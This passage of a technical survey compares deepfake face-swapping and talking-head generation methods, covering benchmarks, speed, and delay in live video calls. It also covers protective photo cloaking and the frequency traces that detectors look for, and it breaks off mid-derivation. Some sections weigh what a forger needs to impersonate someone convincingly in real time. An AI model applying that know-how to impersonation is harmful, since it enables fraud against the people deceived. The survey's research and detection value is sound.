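*SimSwap* (2021) is a widely used GAN design that can put any source face onto any target face. A face-recognition network turns the source photograph into an identity embedding, and an encoder turns the target face into a stack of feature maps. A series of "ID blocks" then modifies the maps. According to *Facke* (2022), a survey of generative models for face swapping, each block normalises, scales and shifts the maps as StyleGAN does, but computes the scale and offset from the identity embedding instead of from styles.

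Suppose a feature map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its value at the corner of the mouth is 3, two standard deviations above the mean. If the embedding gives a scale of 0.4 and an offset of 1, the new value is $0.4 \times 2 + 1 = 1.8$. This is still two standard deviations above the mean, but the map's mean is now 1 and its standard deviation is 0.4. Because the scale and offset are the same at every point, the embedding controls how strongly a feature appears, while the feature's position still comes from the target. A decoder turns the modified maps into a face, and the program pastes it back into the frame.

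SimSwap's developers had no correct answers to train on, since nobody has a photograph of one person's face with another person's identity. They therefore combined several indirect losses. An identity loss compares the embeddings of the result and the source, and an adversarial loss rewards realism. When the source and target show the same person, a reconstruction loss asks for the target image back. A fourth loss, weak feature matching, compares the result with the target through the layers of the discriminator $D$:

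$$L_{\text{wFM}} = \sum_{i=m}^{M} \frac{1}{N_i}\,\|D^{(i)}(x_{\text{swap}}) - D^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\|_1$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of values in layer $i$. The sum starts at layer $m$ and so leaves out the early layers, which respond to fine texture. Matching those too would pull the result back towards the target person's own features.

A GAN swapper runs its network once per frame, which makes it fast. The usual drawback is flicker, because the program processes each frame without reference to earlier ones.

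InSwapper, which the face-analysis project InsightFace distributes, is probably the best-known one-pass face swapper. Researchers usually class it as a GAN, but its architecture and training procedure are undocumented. It produces faces of only 128 by 128 pixels.

### DiffFace: guidance from expert networks

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) presented *DiffFace*, which they believed was the first diffusion-based face swapper. They trained a diffusion model to generate faces from an identity embedding, but found that the embedding alone did not preserve the source identity during sampling. Their sampler therefore uses three more networks at every step: a face-recognition network $D_I$, a face parser $D_F$ that labels the eyes, nose and other parts, and a gaze estimator $D_G$.

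These networks expect clean photographs, so the sampler first computes the current estimate of the finished face, $\hat{x}_0$. It then scores that estimate against the source for identity and against the target for layout and gaze:

$$\mathcal{G} = \lambda_1\big(1-\cos(D_I(x_{\text{src}}), D_I(\hat{x}_0))\big) + \lambda_2\|D_F(x_{\text{tgt}}) - D_F(\hat{x}_0)\|^2 + \lambda_3\|D_G(x_{\text{tgt}}) - D_G(\hat{x}_0)\|^2$$

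The sampler shifts the next noisy image in the direction that reduces $\mathcal{G}$. A user can change the three weights without retraining, whereas a GAN's developers fix the balance between identity and expression during training. To preserve the background, DiffFace also mixes in a noised copy of the target at each step. The mask separating the two images starts at zero and strengthens during sampling, so the target determines the early steps, when broad structure forms.

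DiffFace is slow because each step has to calculate how a change in the noisy image would affect three other networks. In *DiffSwap++*, Bondurant, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured almost 38 seconds per image for DiffFace, against 0.04 seconds for HiFiFace, a GAN.

### DiffSwap and REFace: filling in a masked face

A second group of diffusion swappers uses inpainting. The program erases the target's face, and the model fills the hole with the source person's face. The surroundings stay in place, but erasing the face also removes the target's expression, so the program has to supply it to the model separately.

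DiffSwap gives the model the source identity and a set of landmarks, the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes. Landmarks taken directly from the target would also carry the target's face shape. As Li and colleagues explain, DiffSwap therefore fits a 3D face model to both people, replaces the target's shape with the source's, and derives the landmarks from the combination.

REFace, which Baliah, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Realistic and Efficient Face Swapping*, does more of the work during training. At high noise, a one-step estimate of the finished face is too blurred for a recognition network to identify, so REFace runs several denoising steps during training and applies the identity loss to the sharper result. It also trains with varied masks, so the same model can replace hair or a whole head.

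Bondurant and colleagues compared several swappers on 1,000 pairs of portraits from the CelebA-HQ dataset. Identity retrieval is the share of swapped faces whose closest match among all the source photographs is the correct one. Pose error is the distance between the estimated head angles of the swapped and target faces.

| Method | Family | Seconds per image | Identity retrieval | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
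| HiFiFace | GAN | 0.04 | 86.4% | 3.01 |
| FaceDancer | GAN | 0.80 | 79.0% | 2.32 |
| DiffFace | Diffusion, guidance | 37.77 | 93.0% | 3.19 |
| DiffSwap | Diffusion, inpainting | 5.20 | 16.9% | 2.13 |
| REFace | Diffusion, inpainting | 3.44 | 92.7% | 3.30 |
| DiffSwap++ | Diffusion, inpainting | 3.35 | 94.7% | 3.29 |

DiffSwap has the best pose score because it often leaves the target's face nearly unchanged. A program that returned the target image unaltered would have no pose error, so pose error alone does not measure how well a method swaps faces. Ten volunteers who rated the swaps also put DiffSwap first of four methods for pose and expression, but last for identity.

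### DreamID-V and LivingSwap: keeping the whole target video

Facial landmarks record the shape of a smile but not make-up, shadows or a hand passing in front of the mouth. A third group of face-swapping methods preserves these details by giving the model the complete target video, including the face. Most of these models are diffusion transformers, which split a compressed video into small patches and let every patch exchange information with the others, including those in other frames.

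*DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the model each kind of information in a different way. It stacks the target video and a mask of the face with the noisy video as extra channels, because they must line up with it point by point. It supplies the pose through a separate attention layer and adds the source identity as extra patches that the model can use at any position in the video.

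*Preserving Source Video Realism* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents LivingSwap, a face-swapping model designed for film production. An editor swaps the face in a few keyframes with an image tool and can retouch them by hand. The model then fills in the frames between each pair of keyframes, using the original footage as a reference. It generates 81 frames at a time, and each new stretch starts from the last frame of the previous one to avoid visible jumps. Since only the first and last frames of a stretch need manual work, the developers estimate that the method reduces labour roughly fortyfold.

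### Reversed training pairs

A face-swapping model that is given the whole target face can easily copy it instead of replacing it. To train the model not to, developers need pairs of videos that match in everything except identity. No such pairs exist naturally, so they make them with an existing face swapper.

Suppose a developer has a real video of Anna, and a swapper puts Ben's face on it, perhaps with some flicker and a smudged jawline. The developer then trains a second model to reverse the swap. This model receives the flawed video as its target and a photograph of Anna as its source, and it must reproduce the original video. Since the flaws appear only in the input, the model learns to remove them, so it can produce more realistic videos than the swapper that made its training data.

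LivingSwap's training pairs came from InSwapper. Guo and colleagues instead used a diffusion image swapper to change the first and last frames of each video, and a flow-matching video model to generate the frames between them. They trained first with the generated video as the target, which gave stronger identity transfer, and then with the real video as the target, which restored realism and the background.

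Even then, likeness dropped when a head turned to the side or moved fast. Guo and colleagues added a final stage that gives more weight to frames with poor likeness. Each frame's weight is roughly one divided by its identity similarity, so a profile view scoring 0.4 counts twice as much as a frontal view scoring 0.8. According to *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026), this stage raised DreamID-V's average similarity on its own benchmark from 0.631 to 0.659 and reduced the variation between frames.

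### StreamingSwap: why the usual loss barely registers identity

StreamingSwap, published in October 2026, starts from DreamID-V's trained weights and aims at live video. Its developers, Luo and colleagues, first asked how strongly flow-matching training punishes a model that ignores the source photograph. With a noisy sample $x_\sigma$ at noise level $\sigma$, the model's velocity estimate implies an estimate of the clean video, $\hat{x}_0 = x_\sigma + \sigma v_\theta$. The training loss is then a rescaled reconstruction error:

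$$\|v_\theta - v\|^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\|\hat{x}_0 - x_0\|^2$$

If a model copies its input in a reversed pair, it outputs Ben instead of Anna. The penalty for this depends only on the distance between the two videos in the compressed representation, which is small because they have the same pose, expression, lighting and background.

To measure it, Luo and colleagues took 64 real videos and made five swaps of each, with source faces ranging from the same person to someone very different. Identity similarity varied by more than 0.75 across the swaps, while the average error in the face region varied by less than 0.05. Slightly blurring the original video produced an error of about 0.15, even though the person remained fully recognisable, so the loss can penalise slight blurring as much as a wrong face.

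Their remedy is to add a direct identity loss. During training the program decodes a few frames and compares their embeddings with that of the source photograph:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{id}}\,L_{\text{id}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}(\sigma)\,L_{\text{rec}}$$

The identity loss has a weight of 0.1 throughout. The reconstruction loss has a weight of 10 when noise makes up more than half of the sample and 0.1 otherwise, so reconstruction shapes the overall face and identity has more influence on the details. Without the identity loss, similarity to the source fell from 0.573 to 0.241. Pose, expression and lighting scores improved, as expected if the model was keeping more of the target's own face.

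The other changes save computation. In tests, DreamID-V used most of its computation on background that the target video already supplied. StreamingSwap generates only the patches in an enlarged region around the face and blends the result into the original video. This raised its speed from 2.4 to 6.7 frames per second with almost no change in likeness. Cutting the denoising steps from 25 to 4 raised the speed to 30.3 frames per second, though it may have lost some fine detail.

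The model also needs little memory of earlier frames, because the target video shows how the head moves. Each run takes three compressed frames from the previous output and generates nine new ones. Small errors in that output could build up over a long video, so Luo and colleagues trained the model on sequences it had generated. Reprocessing the overlapping frames lowers the final speed to 21.2 frames per second.

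### Speed and delay in a live call

Luo and colleagues ran StreamingSwap and the competing methods on 200 short film clips with one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The table shows five of the seven methods.

| Method | Family | Identity similarity | Pose error | Lighting error | Frames per second | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | Undocumented, usually classed as a GAN | 0.735 | 6.08 | 0.252 | 28.6 | 0.05 s |
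| BlendFace | GAN | 0.533 | 6.22 | 0.301 | 16.5 | 0.28 s |
| VividFace | Diffusion, inpainting | 0.175 | 8.87 | 0.314 | 0.3 | 28.3 s |
| DreamID-V | Flow matching, full reference | 0.734 | 9.34 | 0.509 | 1.8 | 44.9 s |
| StreamingSwap | Flow matching, full reference | 0.577 | 5.35 | 0.242 | 21.2 | 1.78 s |

StreamingSwap follows the target's pose and lighting best, but its faces resemble the source much less than InSwapper's do. DreamID-V matches InSwapper for likeness but distorts lighting more than any other method in the table. It also distorts pose more than every other method except VividFace, whose pose error is similar.

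Throughput is the number of frames a system finishes per second, and latency is the time one run takes. They differ because video models process frames in batches. DreamID-V generates about 81 frames per run and delivers them all when the run ends, after 45 seconds. For a recorded video only throughput matters, and a patient forger can use any of these systems. A live call needs a short delay, and throughput must at least match the camera's frame rate or the swap falls further and further behind.

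The delay in a call is longer than the latency in the table because the system must wait for the camera to film a batch before it can start processing. StreamingSwap's batch has nine new compressed frames, each covering about four video frames, for a total of about 36. At 20 frames per second, the camera needs 1.8 seconds to film them, and processing takes nearly as long. The other person would see each movement about three and a half seconds late. That delay is acceptable in a one-way livestream but obvious in conversation, and the forger would have to delay the sound to match.

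Smaller batches shorten the wait. With one compressed frame of history and three new ones, Luo and colleagues measured a latency of 0.59 seconds at 19.3 frames per second, with slightly worse pose and lighting. This would bring the total delay to about 1.2 seconds. InSwapper's delay is still much shorter, because it can start on each frame as soon as the camera delivers it and finishes within a twentieth of a second.

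### The CASIA FaceSwapping benchmark

Developers usually test their own systems on footage they have chosen. In May 2026 Li and colleagues published a shared test, CASIA FaceSwapping. It contains 2,582 4K videos of 1,291 people, roughly balanced between Asian, African and Caucasian participants. One set pairs ordinary recordings of people from the same ethnic group, another pairs people from different ethnic groups, and a third pairs an ordinary recording with one that has unusual poses, expressions or lighting.

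The researchers ran 14 public face swappers, and only two of them, DiffSwap and Face-Adapter, use diffusion. The Fréchet distance in the table compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values mean the generated images are more realistic.

| Method | Family | Identity retrieval, ordinary pairs | Identity retrieval, varied pose, expression or lighting | Pose error, ordinary pairs | Fréchet distance, ordinary pairs |
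|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | Listed as GAN | 96.9% | 95.1% | 2.84 | 30.5 |
| Face-Adapter | Diffusion | 95.5% | 88.8% | 4.38 | 23.8 |
| HiFiFace | GAN with 3D model | 93.4% | 83.6% | 3.59 | 20.4 |
| SimSwap | GAN | 90.0% | 81.5% | 2.14 | 21.8 |
| FaceDancer | GAN | 72.8% | 62.5% | 3.42 | 19.1 |
| DiffSwap | Diffusion | 15.6% | 14.4% | 3.67 | 96.6 |

The InsightFace entry, presumably InSwapper, transferred identity best, and its retrieval rate fell by less than two percentage points when pose, expression or lighting varied. One diffusion method came close to it and the other ranked near the bottom, so model family alone is a poor predictor of swap quality. Scores also depend on the footage. Face-Adapter scored 0.66 for identity similarity on these seated speakers but only 0.13 on the film clips of Luo and colleagues. The benchmark leaves out the reference-guided video models,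 so it compares older GANs only with early diffusion swappers.

### ALADDIN: a flow-matching model trained like a GAN

ALADDIN closes much of the gap in speed by combining the two families. Sumsub, an identity-verification company, and Constructor University in Bremen announced it in November 2026. In the technical paper, *ALADDIN*, Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) start from FLUX.1-Krea-dev, a flow-matching image model that normally needs many steps, and retrain it to swap a face in one step. The model treats the encoded target photograph as a slightly noisy sample, at noise level 0.2, and uses a single velocity estimate to turn it into the finished swap.

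The training signal for realism comes from a discriminator, as in a GAN. This discriminator takes as input the image's internal features from a frozen copy of FLUX, which already encode what a plausible face looks like. Giving it the compressed image directly raised the Fréchet distance from 4.6 to 17.0, which was worse than using no discriminator. A second training stage uses reversed pairs, with ALADDIN's first version doing the swaps.

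ALADDIN takes 0.29 seconds per swap on an H100, a data-centre card. APPLE, a leading 28-step diffusion swapper with the same architecture, takes 5.80 seconds, so ALADDIN is about 20 times faster. The Datatech Times' *Sumsub and Constructor University unveil ALADDIN deepfake model* (2026) gives the figure as 28, which is the ratio of network passes. The measured speedup is smaller because both systems also have to locate the face, compute the embedding and decode the image. At 3.4 images per second, ALADDIN is still far slower than InSwapper, and nothing in its training keeps successive video frames consistent.

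On 1,000 pairs of high-quality portraits, ALADDIN and APPLE had Fréchet distances of 3.1 and 3.2, against 5.9 for SimSwap and 8.7 for InSwapper. The gap largely disappeared on frames from FaceForensics++, a collection of ordinary online videos. There ALADDIN scored 1.8, SimSwap 2.1, APPLE 2.2 and InSwapper 2.7. Diffusion may therefore look only slightly better than an older GAN in the kind of footage that a deceptive video would imitate.

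Shchekotov and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers measure likeness. Developers train many swappers against one recognition network, and earlier studies then scored them with the same network. REFace's identity similarity was 0.64 on the network it had trained against and 0.39 on an independent one. InfoSwap, a GAN, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. StreamingSwap and DreamID-V both used ArcFace networks in training, and Luo and colleagues scored all methods with ArcFace, so the similarities in their comparison may also be too high.

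### Protecting photographs before publication

Since most swappers depend on an identity embedding, a person can try to spoil it in advance. A protective program adds a faint pattern $\delta$ to a photograph before its owner publishes it. In its simplest form, the program looks for the pattern that moves the embedding $f$ as far as possible while changing no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

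$$\max_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The photograph looks the same to a viewer, but the swapper receives someone else's embedding and draws the wrong face. *NullSwap* (2025), which calls this approach identity cloaking, notes that the usual pipeline for arbitrary faces extracts an embedding from the source and injects it into the target. The original autoencoder program learns a face directly from pixels, so a pattern aimed at the embedding has much less to disrupt. The defence by Wang and colleagues also disrupts face detection and attention, so it does not depend on the embedding alone.

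A protective pattern first has to survive the swapper. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phantom* that a swapper separates identity from style and discards the style, which can remove part of the pattern. Earlier methods also let the pattern spread into areas that have little to do with identity. *Phantom* restricts where the pattern can appear and chooses which direction to push the embedding.

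Resizing is a further obstacle. ArcFace networks typically take a face of 112 by 112 pixels. If the face in the original photograph is 896 pixels wide, each pixel the network receives is an average of about 64 original ones. Averaging would shrink independent random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel to about 1 level. A smooth pattern would survive but is easier for people to notice. JPEG compression has a similar effect, since it discards faint, fine detail first. A designer can include both operations when searching for the pattern, but cannot know in advance which settings a website or forger will use.

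The forger also chooses the recognition network. The drop in REFace's score on an unfamiliar network suggests that a protective pattern tuned to one network may work less well on another. A modern swapper needs only one clean photograph, so protecting new pictures does little for anyone who already has unprotected ones online.

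## Animating a still photograph into a talking video

A face swapper takes movement from a filmed performance, but a talking-head generator may have only a photograph and a recording of speech, so it has to create the movement of the lips, eyes and head.

Researchers use "diffusion" for three designs. In motion-space generation, a diffusion model produces only a sequence of movements, and another network renders the person. In frame-space generation, a latent diffusion model generates every frame. In whole-scene generation, a general video model produces the speaker, clothes, room and camera movement together.

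### Lip replacement, warping and 3D face models

Wav2Lip, a GAN-based program from 2020, redraws the mouth in an existing video to fit a new soundtrack. During training, a separate "lip-sync expert" network scores how well the mouth matches the sound. The rest of the head keeps its original motion, so if the input is a still photograph, only the mouth moves. *JoyVASA* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that speech is only weakly correlated with head movement and the rest of the expression. A program that learns only lip synchronisation therefore learns little about either.

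Keypoint warping animates the whole head, but it needs a driving video. The program finds a small set of points on the photograph and on each driving frame, measures how they move, and extends that motion to the areas around them. A network then draws the warped face and fills in the parts the photograph did not show. The First Order Motion Model gives each point a local shift, rotation and stretch. Its successor, face vid2vid, places the points in three dimensions so the program can turn the head.

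SadTalker, from 2023, replaced the driving video with audio. It uses a 3D morphable model, which describes a face as an average shape plus weighted identity directions $U_i$ and expression directions $V_j$:

$$S = \bar S + \sum_i a_i U_i + \sum_j b_j V_j$$

The photograph fixes the identity weights $a_i$, while the audio determines the expression weights $b_j$ and the head pose for each frame. The face vid2vid renderer then draws the result. The fixed list of expression directions is the weak point because it cannot represent every subtle or lopsided movement.

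### Motion-space generation: VASA-1, Ditto, JoyVASA and FLOAT

People can say the same sentence with many different head movements. A network trained on squared error averages these movements and produces a nearly still head, whereas a diffusion model samples one plausible sequence of movements.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *VASA-1*, a Microsoft system, apply this idea to a compact description of movement. Their encoders split a photograph into a 3D appearance volume, an identity code, a head pose and a code for facial movement. The diffusion model generates only the pose and movement codes. It receives a noisy motion sequence $X^t$ and conditions $C$, chiefly features of the speech, and learns to estimate the clean sequence $X^0$ directly:

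$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\;\|X^0 - H(X^t, t, C)\|^2\;\right]$$

A user can also set the gaze direction, the distance from the camera and an emotional tone. The system processes long recordings in segments and uses the last few frames of each segment to continue the movement smoothly into the next.

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the audio. On one-minute clips, it raised VASA-1's lip-sync score from 7.1 to 8.0. Real videos scored 7.2, so the higher score suggests exaggerated articulation rather than greater realism. Even stronger guidance made the mouth open too wide on loud sounds and the head jitter during fast speech.

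Ditto and JoyVASA generate movement for an existing renderer, LivePortrait, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LivePortrait*, built by extending face vid2vid. LivePortrait represents a face by 3D keypoints. If $x_c$ holds the person's keypoints in a neutral, forward-facing position, their positions in a frame are

$$x = s\,(x_c R + \delta) + t$$

where $R$ rotates the head, $\delta$ changes the expression, $s$ sets the size and $t$ shifts the head across the picture. Take a mouth corner at (0.30, −0.40), ignoring depth, on a head that faces forward. A slight smile adds (0.05, 0.04), the head moves closer so that $s = 1.2$, and it shifts by (0.10, 0). The corner ends up at (0.52, −0.43), and the renderer moves the nearby skin with it. Identity stays fairly stable because $x_c$ and the skin's appearance come from the photograph in every frame.

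The separation between movement and identity is incomplete. *Ditto* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives its diffusion model the person's neutral keypoints as well as the audio. Without them, the lip-sync score fell from 8.1 to 6.9. JoyVASA uses no information from the image when generating movement. It produces the same kind of movement for any face, so it can also animate animals.

Both systems also penalise errors in the change from one frame to the next. Suppose a jaw should open by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three frames. The estimates 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 have the same total squared error, 0.03, but the first opens smoothly while the second pauses and then jumps. The total squared error in the frame-to-frame changes is 0 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so this loss favours smooth movement.

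*FLOAT* (Ki, Min and Chae, 2024) uses flow matching instead of ordinary diffusion. It represents movement as a weighted sum of 20 learned orthogonal directions, so a user can adjust one, such as a turn of the head, without changing the others. It needs about 10 sampling steps.

These systems are fast because a movement code is small. VASA-1 produces 512 by 512 pixel video at up to 40 frames per second on one RTX 4090 after an initial delay of 170 milliseconds. FLOAT reaches 41 frames per second on a V100, an older data-centre card. On an A100, Ditto needs 0.9 seconds of computation for each second of streamed video and shows its first frame after 385 milliseconds.

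Errors in these talking videos come from both the generated movement and the renderer. VASA-1 heads moved about 40% less than real heads in interview and news clips. VASA-1 does not model the separate motion of hair and clothing, and skin texture can appear stuck in place as the face moves. In early versions of Ditto, the eyes moved with the head instead of staying on the camera. Its developers corrected this with measurements from an actor who turned their head while looking at the lens.

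### How the renderers were trained

In a motion-space system, the diffusion model generates motion, and a separate renderer produces the pixels. Ditto and JoyVASA both use LivePortrait as the renderer. Guo and colleagues class LivePortrait as a non-diffusion method and trained it with GAN losses from three discriminators, one each for the whole image, the face and the lips. FLOAT's renderer was also trained against separate discriminators for the full image, the eyes and the lips, with a discriminator design taken from StyleGAN2.

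VASA-1's decoder was probably trained adversarially too. Xu and colleagues adapted their basic losses from *MegaPortraits* (Drobyshev, Chelishev and colleagues, 2022), an earlier face animator trained against a discriminator that scores image patches at several scales, but they do not list the losses they kept.

In experiments with FLOAT, the motion generator had little effect on the quality of single frames. When Ki and colleagues cut the sampling from 10 steps to 2, the Fréchet distance between generated and real frames rose only from 21.1 to 21.8, but the head became shaky and the expression static. When they replaced flow matching with a 50-step diffusion model, the distance was 21.2, and it was mainly lip synchronisation that got worse. Going from 2 steps to 20 added only about 4 milliseconds per frame, so at the usual 10 steps roughly nine-tenths of the running time is spent on other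 work, mostly rendering.

Such a video may therefore contain no pixel traces of diffusion for a detector to find. Dataset labels can hide this problem. *Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Ditto, JoyVASA, Hallo and Sonic together as diffusion, although diffusion generates the image content in Hallo and Sonic and only the movement in Ditto and JoyVASA. On this collection, 15 of 17 existing detectors had an AUROC below 72%.

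Newer systems combine the components differently. *No Distillation Needed* (2026) uses a single-pass GAN to generate the facial movement, and reports that it matches or beats diffusion with a fraction of the computation. *Decoupled Self-Forcing Distillation for Streaming Talking Head Generation* (2026) instead pairs a compact motion code with a diffusion renderer, because renderers that warp a photograph handle fine detail and consistency over time poorly.

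### Frame-space generation: EMO, Hallo and Sonic

EMO, which researchers at Alibaba presented in 2024, extends Stable Diffusion from still images to video. A second copy of the denoising network, ReferenceNet, processes the photograph and passes the resulting features to the main network through attention layers. The main network can then copy details of skin, hair and clothing that an identity embedding would omit. Temporal layers link the frames of a clip, and features of the speech enter through cross-attention, much as a text prompt does in Stable Diffusion.

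Hallo uses the same design but has separate audio attention for the lips, expression and head pose. Sonic builds on Stable Video Diffusion, which already has temporal layers.

Audio determines lip movement far more closely than head movement, so many of these systems take extra guidance, such as a box around the face, a set of landmarks or a target speed of movement. This guidance steadies the video, but Ki and colleagues argue that it also limits how naturally the head can move.

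Most of these models generate about 10 frames at a time, or 0.4 seconds of video. A one-minute speech therefore takes about 150 runs, each of which has to continue from the one before. Li and colleagues found that teeth changed shape and texture between frames in the output of Hallo, Hallo2 and a related system, EchoMimic. On drawn or painted portraits, Hallo and Hallo2 gradually added wrinkles, odd shadows and background defects. Ki and colleagues also report flicker and noisy frames. This is probably because the model redraws every detail in each frame, whereas LivePortrait keeps moving the same stored appearance.

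Redrawing everything is also slow. In tests on an A100, Hallo took 53 seconds to generate one second of video and EchoMimic took 36 seconds, while Ditto took 0.6 seconds when not streaming. On the older V100, Hallo generated 0.24 frames per second.

The extra computation can produce livelier movement. Li and colleagues asked ten people to compare pairs of clips. Ditto won 84% of its comparisons for visual quality and 81% for lip synchronisation, but only 49% for natural expression and head movement. EchoMimic and Hallo2 each won 59% for expression and head movement, though Hallo won 33%. Ditto's developers suspect that its motion code smooths away some quick movements. Neither design consistently preserves likeness better. Hallo's identity similarity was higher than FLOAT's in one comparison (0.87 against 0.84) and lower than Ditto's in another (0.81 against 0.86).

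In Hallo, diffusion determines the picture's content down to a fairly fine grid, but Stable Diffusion's adversarially trained decoder still produces the final pixels. The table compares how much of each frame the diffusion or flow-matching model generates.

| System | Generated for each frame | Network that draws the pixels | Adversarial loss in that network's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASA-1 | Head-pose and facial-movement codes | Decoder based on MegaPortraits | Probably |
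| Ditto, JoyVASA | Keypoint movement and head pose (265 numbers in Ditto) | LivePortrait | Yes |
| FLOAT | Motion code of 512 numbers | FLOAT's own decoder | Yes |
| Hallo | Compressed image of 64 × 64 points, or 16,384 numbers | Stable Diffusion's decoder | Yes |

### Whole-scene generation: Veo, Wan and HunyuanVideo

A general video model has no separate part for faces. It can start from a text prompt alone or from a prompt and a first frame. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven such models to make 2,420 clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Their prompts described each speaker's appearance, the background, the lighting and the framing. Such a prompt produces someone who fits the description, but adding a first frame gives the model a particular person's face.

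Three of the models are open: Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Lightricks' LTX 2.3. They run diffusion or flow matching on a compressed version of the whole clip, so the face, hair, hands and background can move together. Because they process all the frames at once, early frames can depend on later ones.

The other four are closed: Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6. Google has described Veo 3, the version before 3.1, as a latent diffusion model.

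Text-prompted video models give less control over speech than talking-head systems. A text prompt can make a person appear to speak, but it can't make the mouth follow a particular recording. Models such as LTX-2 generate sound and picture together, so the lips can match the voice, but the voice is generated rather than recorded. To make the lips follow a chosen recording, a developer has to add an audio input to the model, or a forger has to replace the lips afterwards.

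The photograph fixes the person's appearance only in the first frame. If the head turns, the model has to invent the side that the photograph did not show, and the likeness can drift over a longer clip. Wan 2.2 took about 33 minutes to make five seconds of video on one H200, a high-end data-centre GPU. HunyuanVideo 1.5 took about 12 minutes and a distilled LTX 2.3 took about 3, which is still about 36 times slower than real time.

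### Real-time systems in 2026

Motion-space systems already ran live in 2024, and models that draw the whole picture can now run live too. Developers first have to retrain a video model to be causal, meaning that each chunk of video depends only on earlier chunks, and to use only a few denoising steps.

*Where and When to Force* (2026) describes a common recipe, Self Forcing. A fast "student" model generates a video chunk by chunk, continuing from its own earlier output as it will have to in use. The training program adds noise to the result and gives it to two diffusion models. One is the slow original model, which indicates how to make the noisy video more like real footage. The other learns from the student's output and indicates how to make the video more typical of the student. The student's parameters $\theta$ receive the gradient

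$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big(s_{\text{student}}(x_t) - s_{\text{real}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the student's video, $x_t$ is its noisy version and the two $s$ terms are the directions. When they agree, the student's videos are statistically like the original model's, and the update vanishes. One risk is that the fast model learns to play safe and barely moves. *Where and When to Force* therefore adds real video to the training at high noise levels, where broad movement takes shape.

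The table lists four systems from 2026 alongside the faster ones from 2024. The developers measured the speeds themselves, using different picture sizes and hardware.

| System | What it generates | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASA-1 (2024) | Movement | 40 frames per second, 0.17 s delay | One RTX 4090 |
| FLOAT (2024) | Movement | 41 frames per second | One V100 |
| *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) | Whole picture, from Wan 2.2 5B | Real time, first frame after 2.6 s | Separate cards for the model and decoder |
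| *LeapTalk* (2026) | Video chunks, one step each | Up to 200 frames per second | One graphics card |
| *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) | Picture and sound, from LTX-2 | Real time for minutes, 33 times faster than LTX-2 | One H200 |
| *AVTR-1* (2026) | Movement | Real time | Data-centre and consumer cards |

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that MuseTalk, a lip-replacement program, runs at 30 frames per second on a V100. Li and colleagues, using the faster A100, needed 2.2 seconds for each second of video, or about 11 frames per second. These rates may not be comparable, since they may cover different parts of the process, such as the drawing network alone or the full pipeline.

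About 1.6 seconds of InteractiveAvatar's 2.6-second delay come from a language model producing a spoken reply, a step that a forger speaking in a live call would not need. That leaves about 0.95 seconds. Collecting enough speech for each batch of three compressed frames would add roughly half a second, if each compressed frame covers about four video frames, as in StreamingSwap. The total would be near 1.5 seconds, several times VASA-1's delay.

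A convincing caller also has to react while the other person speaks. AVTR-1 generates frames continuously, even when it is not speaking, and its developers score it on listening behaviour as well as lip synchronisation. Lighting is another giveaway that developers are working on. *LuxAvatar* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a movable 3D head from one portrait and uses a two-step video diffusion model to draw it under changing light in real time. The 3D model supplies the movement and diffusion does the drawing, the reverse of VASA-1.

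## Statistical traces that GANs and diffusion models leave in images

In every method described so far, a network produces the final pixels, and it can leave patterns that cameras do not produce. Most of these patterns are too faint to see in one image, so researchers find them by averaging many images from the same generator and measuring how strong the detail is at each scale.

### The spectrum of an image

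A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. For a greyscale image $I$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the wave with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ cycles across it has the value

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m,\,n} I(m,n)\; e^{-2\pi i\,(um/H \,+\, vn/W)}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ index the pixel rows and columns, and the squared magnitude $|F(u,v)|^2$ is the power at frequency $(u,v)$. At $u=v=0$ the formula adds up the pixel values, so $F(0,0)$ measures overall brightness. Low frequencies carry broad shading, such as that of a cheek, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as eyelashes and pores. The highest frequency along a row is 0.5 cycles per pixel, where the wave switches between light and dark at every pixel.

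In photographs, the power averaged over all directions falls with the frequency $f$ in a fairly regular way:

$$S(f) \propto f^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2$$

Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter. A generated image can have too little or too much fine detail, which changes the slope of this curve. It can also have sharp peaks at particular frequencies, which correspond to a faint, regular grid in the picture.

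Researchers usually look for a grid by subtracting a denoised or blurred copy of each image from the original, which leaves mostly fine texture, and then averaging the spectra of what remains. Textures such as hair and wallpaper differ between images, so they average into a smooth background. A grid that is in the same place in every image shows up as bright points.

### Why upsampling leaves a grid

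A GAN's generator starts from a small grid and enlarges it several times. It often does this with a transposed convolution layer, which puts zeros between the existing values and then runs a learned filter over the result.

The smallest case is a row of two values, $[a, b]$. Its transform also has two entries: $a+b$, the overall brightness, and $a-b$, the difference between the neighbours. With zeros inserted, the row becomes $[a, 0, b, 0]$, and its transform is

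$$X[k] = a + b\,e^{-2\pi i\,(2k/4)} = a + b\,(-1)^k, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

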